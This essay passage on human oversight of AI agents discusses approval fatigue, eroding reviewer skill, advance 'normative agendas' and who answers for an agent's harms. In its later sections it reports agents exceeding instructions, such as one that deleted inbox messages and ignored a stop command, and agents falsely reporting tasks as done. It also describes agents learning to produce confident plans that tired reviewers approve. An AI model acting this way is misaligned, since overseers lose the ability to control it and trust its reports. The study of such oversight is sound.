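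Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them members of the convention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty at the conference, and Reuters put the number at about 100. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention has only 128 member states, and because it works by consensus, any one of them can block a proposal.

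The Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. It still wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations, since no single state can veto a proposal there. A treaty negotiated there could come sooner and be stricter, but it wouldn't bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they chose to join.

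## Applying the standard to software agents that act in long sequences

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to set its limits beforehand because she may not be able to intervene later. Someone who hands work to a software agent is in a similar position, though she usually has less at stake and can change the limits the next day. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that works as a secretary for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges or declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour.

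Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours. If the professor spent 30 seconds approving each of those 320 decisions, it would take her two hours and 40 minutes a day, and the agent would save her little or no time on email. If she instead read a summary every Friday, the agent might already have sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, and she couldn't get it back.

The summary may also hide what went wrong. The figures below are invented, but the pattern comes from Baum and colleagues.

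| Who asked for a meeting | Requests in the week | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 15 |
| Collaborators | 20 | 3 |
| Journalists | 10 | 2 |

The agent had a good reason for every refusal, such as the slot already being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, when they get stuck, while collaborators and journalists book weeks ahead. So the students lost most of their supervision, which the professor would never have wanted. If her summary gives only the total, 20 of 50 requests declined, she won't notice. Somebody would have to count the students' requests separately, and they would only do that if they already knew that supervision mattered to her.

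Having her approve each refusal wouldn't have helped much either, since she would probably have agreed with all 15. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information someone needs to judge it.

### Approval fatigue

Step-by-step approval also wears people out. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

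According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through each session was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

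Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't risking their own files, and programmers may be more careful with their own work. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 programmers who use such agents, also found plenty of careless approval. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

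Experienced users rely less on approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. The share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users are switching from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. That may be true, but they often interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent being slow or lacking technical details.

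### How supervision may erode the supervisor's skills

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that fatigue is only part of the problem. A user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's facts, judging whether its steps are safe and predicting their consequences. The agent also produces material faster than she can read it. The more she leaves to the agent, the less she practises weighing evidence. Their conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" extends Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents.

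They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may train agents on it. If a tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, an agent trained on her approvals learns to write more of them, which makes it even easier for her to stop thinking.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from studies of other kinds of work, such as the Polish study of endoscopists, and nobody has yet spent years following people who supervise agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe it as a risk and haven't measured it.

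Some of their remedies, such as planting errors, practising without the agent, and having the user record her own view before she sees the agent's, are familiar from the supervision of other machines. They also suggest that the agent finish a sensible unit of work and show it all at once, while software checks anything that doesn't need judgement. An employer could watch for approvals that stay quick as the work gets harder, schedule breaks, and let colleagues share long jobs. It should also choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the work.

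Breaks and planted errors work even when the reviewer's judgement has already declined. But monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to judge the reviewer's performance. Many of the remedies also assume an employer. The professor has nobody to share shifts with, and she benefits from every approval because it gets her email done.

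Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three opposing views, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine finds pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Search engines and agents do differ in this way, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users may be a sign that people are adapting to some extent.

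Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a user needs attention to read an explanation, and that no screen design can make up for a session that has gone on too long.

The third view is that better training will produce agents that need no supervision. The reply is that nobody has shown this, and that tired people's ratings are a poor guide for such training. This doesn't rule out using other software to supervise agents, and in Anthropic's experiment software was much better than people at spotting dangerous commands. But an automated check can't protect the professor's students unless somebody has instructed it to take them into account.

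### Oversight set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that she tell the agent what matters before it starts. They call these instructions a normative agenda, meant to make the agent respond to distal reasons, such as her commitment to her students, as well as to whether a slot is free. An agenda has four parts, and the table shows what she might write.

| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
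| Purposes | Answer routine messages within a day, and put supervision ahead of press requests |
| Permissions | The agent may decline meetings, but it may not send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Students often ask late because they are stuck, so short notice is a poor reason to refuse them |
| Conditions for handing back control | Stop and ask after declining five students in one week |

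With the last instruction alone, she would have learned of the problem after the fifth refusal instead of the fifteenth. So she still has to step in during the work, and advance oversight determines when she should.

New facts can override the considerations, which makes them different from fixed rules. For example, the professor may be happy for the agent to turn down journalists she doesn't know, but not an old collaborator who is writing a newspaper article. She can't list every exception, so the agent needs to know the reason for a rule as well as the rule.

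She doesn't have to come up with all of these reasons herself, because many come with her roles as a supervisor, an employee bound by confidentiality and a grant holder. Since the reasons belong to her in those roles, Baum and colleagues think they can identify who is responsible, despite Veluwenkamp's objection that everyone may share the same moral reasons.

Writing an agenda doesn't make the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to such reasons, build checks into how it makes decisions, or restrict it from outside, for example by blocking its access to a folder. Baum and colleagues expect a real system to need all three.

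After the agent has worked for a while, the professor inspects the record and revises the agenda. She may discover a commitment she hadn't thought to write down, such as the one to her students. She may also find that the agent sent a manuscript to six people, each with a good reason to see it, but that together this was a wider circulation than she would allow. Her students and collaborators may also raise objections. She repeats the process, with quick checks every day or so and a broader review when her job or projects change.

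This places three demands on the software. It has to let her express reasons and exceptions as well as rigid rules. It has to keep a record she can read, and she could not read a million machine-written justifications. It has to apply her revisions before the next inspection, or she will be checking work the agent did under the old instructions.

### Strict moral answerability

Suppose the professor writes a sensible agenda and inspects the record conscientiously, but the agent still exposes a collaborator's draft, in an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. By Matthias's reasoning, nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues disagree, drawing on work by one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

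1. A person's roles give her duties to guard against certain kinds of harm, such as leaks of her colleagues' unpublished work.
2. When she delegates to an agent, she carries out those duties by writing, checking and revising the agenda.
3. She therefore had an opportunity to take precautions against this kind of harm, even if she couldn't have foreseen this particular leak.
4. If such harm occurs, a person who had that opportunity owes an account to the people she was supposed to protect.

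They call this strict moral answerability. Like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. She owes an explanation, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame.

She can answer by justifying what happened, for instance by showing that the agent was right to decline certain meetings. She might instead offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda was faulty but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. She could also argue that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can apologise. She is open to blame only if her answer fails.

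The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did. The professor had no such chance if she couldn't have foreseen the leak. Kiener replies that taking precautions beforehand is also a way of responding to those reasons.

Kiener's reply is convincing about the duty to explain. A driver who hits a child through no fault of her own still does something wrong if she drives away without speaking to the parents. The collaborator will get an honest account of what the professor did to protect his work. If he also wants someone to blame, he is no better off than the cyclist injured by the carefully made car. The account doesn't settle the separate question of who should compensate him.

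### Who answers for each failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, human or otherwise, that can cause things to go wrong. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The professor writes nothing about students, though she should have thought of them | The professor |
| Translation | She writes that supervision comes first, but the software turns this into a rule that accepts every message containing the word "student" | The provider of the agent |
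| Compliance | The software represents her ban on sending manuscripts correctly, but the agent sends one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the record with the agenda | The professor if she didn't bother, or the provider if the software kept no readable record |

These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside. If the professor told the agent to "respect confidentiality" and it sent out a manuscript, the provider can say her instruction was too vague, and she can say the agent ignored it. A tracking test might help. Someone could replace the instruction with an explicit ban in a test run. If the agent still sends the manuscript, vagueness wasn't the only problem.

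More than one party may be answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues say that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's, so the professor and the provider can each owe the collaborator a full account. The remaining problem, they say, is deciding who should answer first. This may be harder than they suggest, because each can send the collaborator to the other, as SCHUFA did when it said that the banks made the decisions. A contract that names who must answer him first would help.

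Their account covers a single person who oversees one or more agents. They say it needs further work before anyone can apply it to several people who share oversight, an organisation acting as overseer, or agents that negotiate with one another.

### Moral luck

Two professors might write the same agenda for their software agents with equal care. One has a quiet term, while the other has a student with an urgent problem that neither professor had thought of, and the agent puts the student off until it is too late. Only the second professor has any harm to answer for, which may seem unfair.

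Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains, but it now concerns whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up. They say this doesn't turn bad luck into fault, because the unlucky professor can still be excused if she couldn't reasonably have anticipated the problem. This is acceptable as long as she owes only an explanation. If her university punished her and praised her colleague, it would be treating luck as fault. It should judge both agendas by what she and her colleague could have known when they wrote them.

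### The illusion of control

An agenda, a set of logs and a schedule of inspections could look impressive without affecting what the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal can't prevent such oversight theatre, but they think the proposal makes it easier to recognise.

The best available test of rules set in advance had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, and some had a model review the actions. Others chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

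The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

This wasn't a test of the whole proposal, because Yan's participants didn't write purposes or considerations and couldn't inspect a week's work and revise their rules. But it did expose a weakness in the proposal, which is that handing back control does little good if the person then simply clicks "approve". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because attention is limited, a safeguard that asks five times may protect someone better than one that asks 300 times. The professor should therefore decide whatever she can beforehand.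 If she never wants unpublished work to leave the group, she should forbid it, and save "ask me" for cases where her answer might vary.

### Agents that exceed their limits

An agent may also ignore a clear instruction. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In 2026, AI developers' own agents exceeded their authority, so expertise doesn't always prevent this.

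Small failure rates add up over long sequences of decisions. Suppose the secretary agent keeps to its limits in 999 of every 1,000 decisions, and its failures are independent. At 320 decisions a day, it will break a limit on about 27% of days, or more than one working day a week on average.

An agent can obey its permissions and still do more than its user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, several participants described agents that stayed within the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked. The professor's agent, if permitted to send email, might promise a collaborator a chapter that the professor has no time to write.

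Inspection is also unreliable if it depends on the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents in which some reported completing tasks they hadn't completed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The professor, or software she trusts, needs a log that the agent can't edit.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent can't meet their demands, people should put off using it, and they think the record so far suggests that current agents don't meet them. They leave open whether using one anyway would breach Article 14 of the AI Act. Waiting would be excessive for an agent that only sorts messages and drafts replies, since the professor can correct its mistakes before they do much harm. But she can't undo the release of a manuscript, so she should keep the manuscripts out of the agent's reach. If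 a task requires access to them and she can't reliably stop the agent from sending them out, she should do that task herself.
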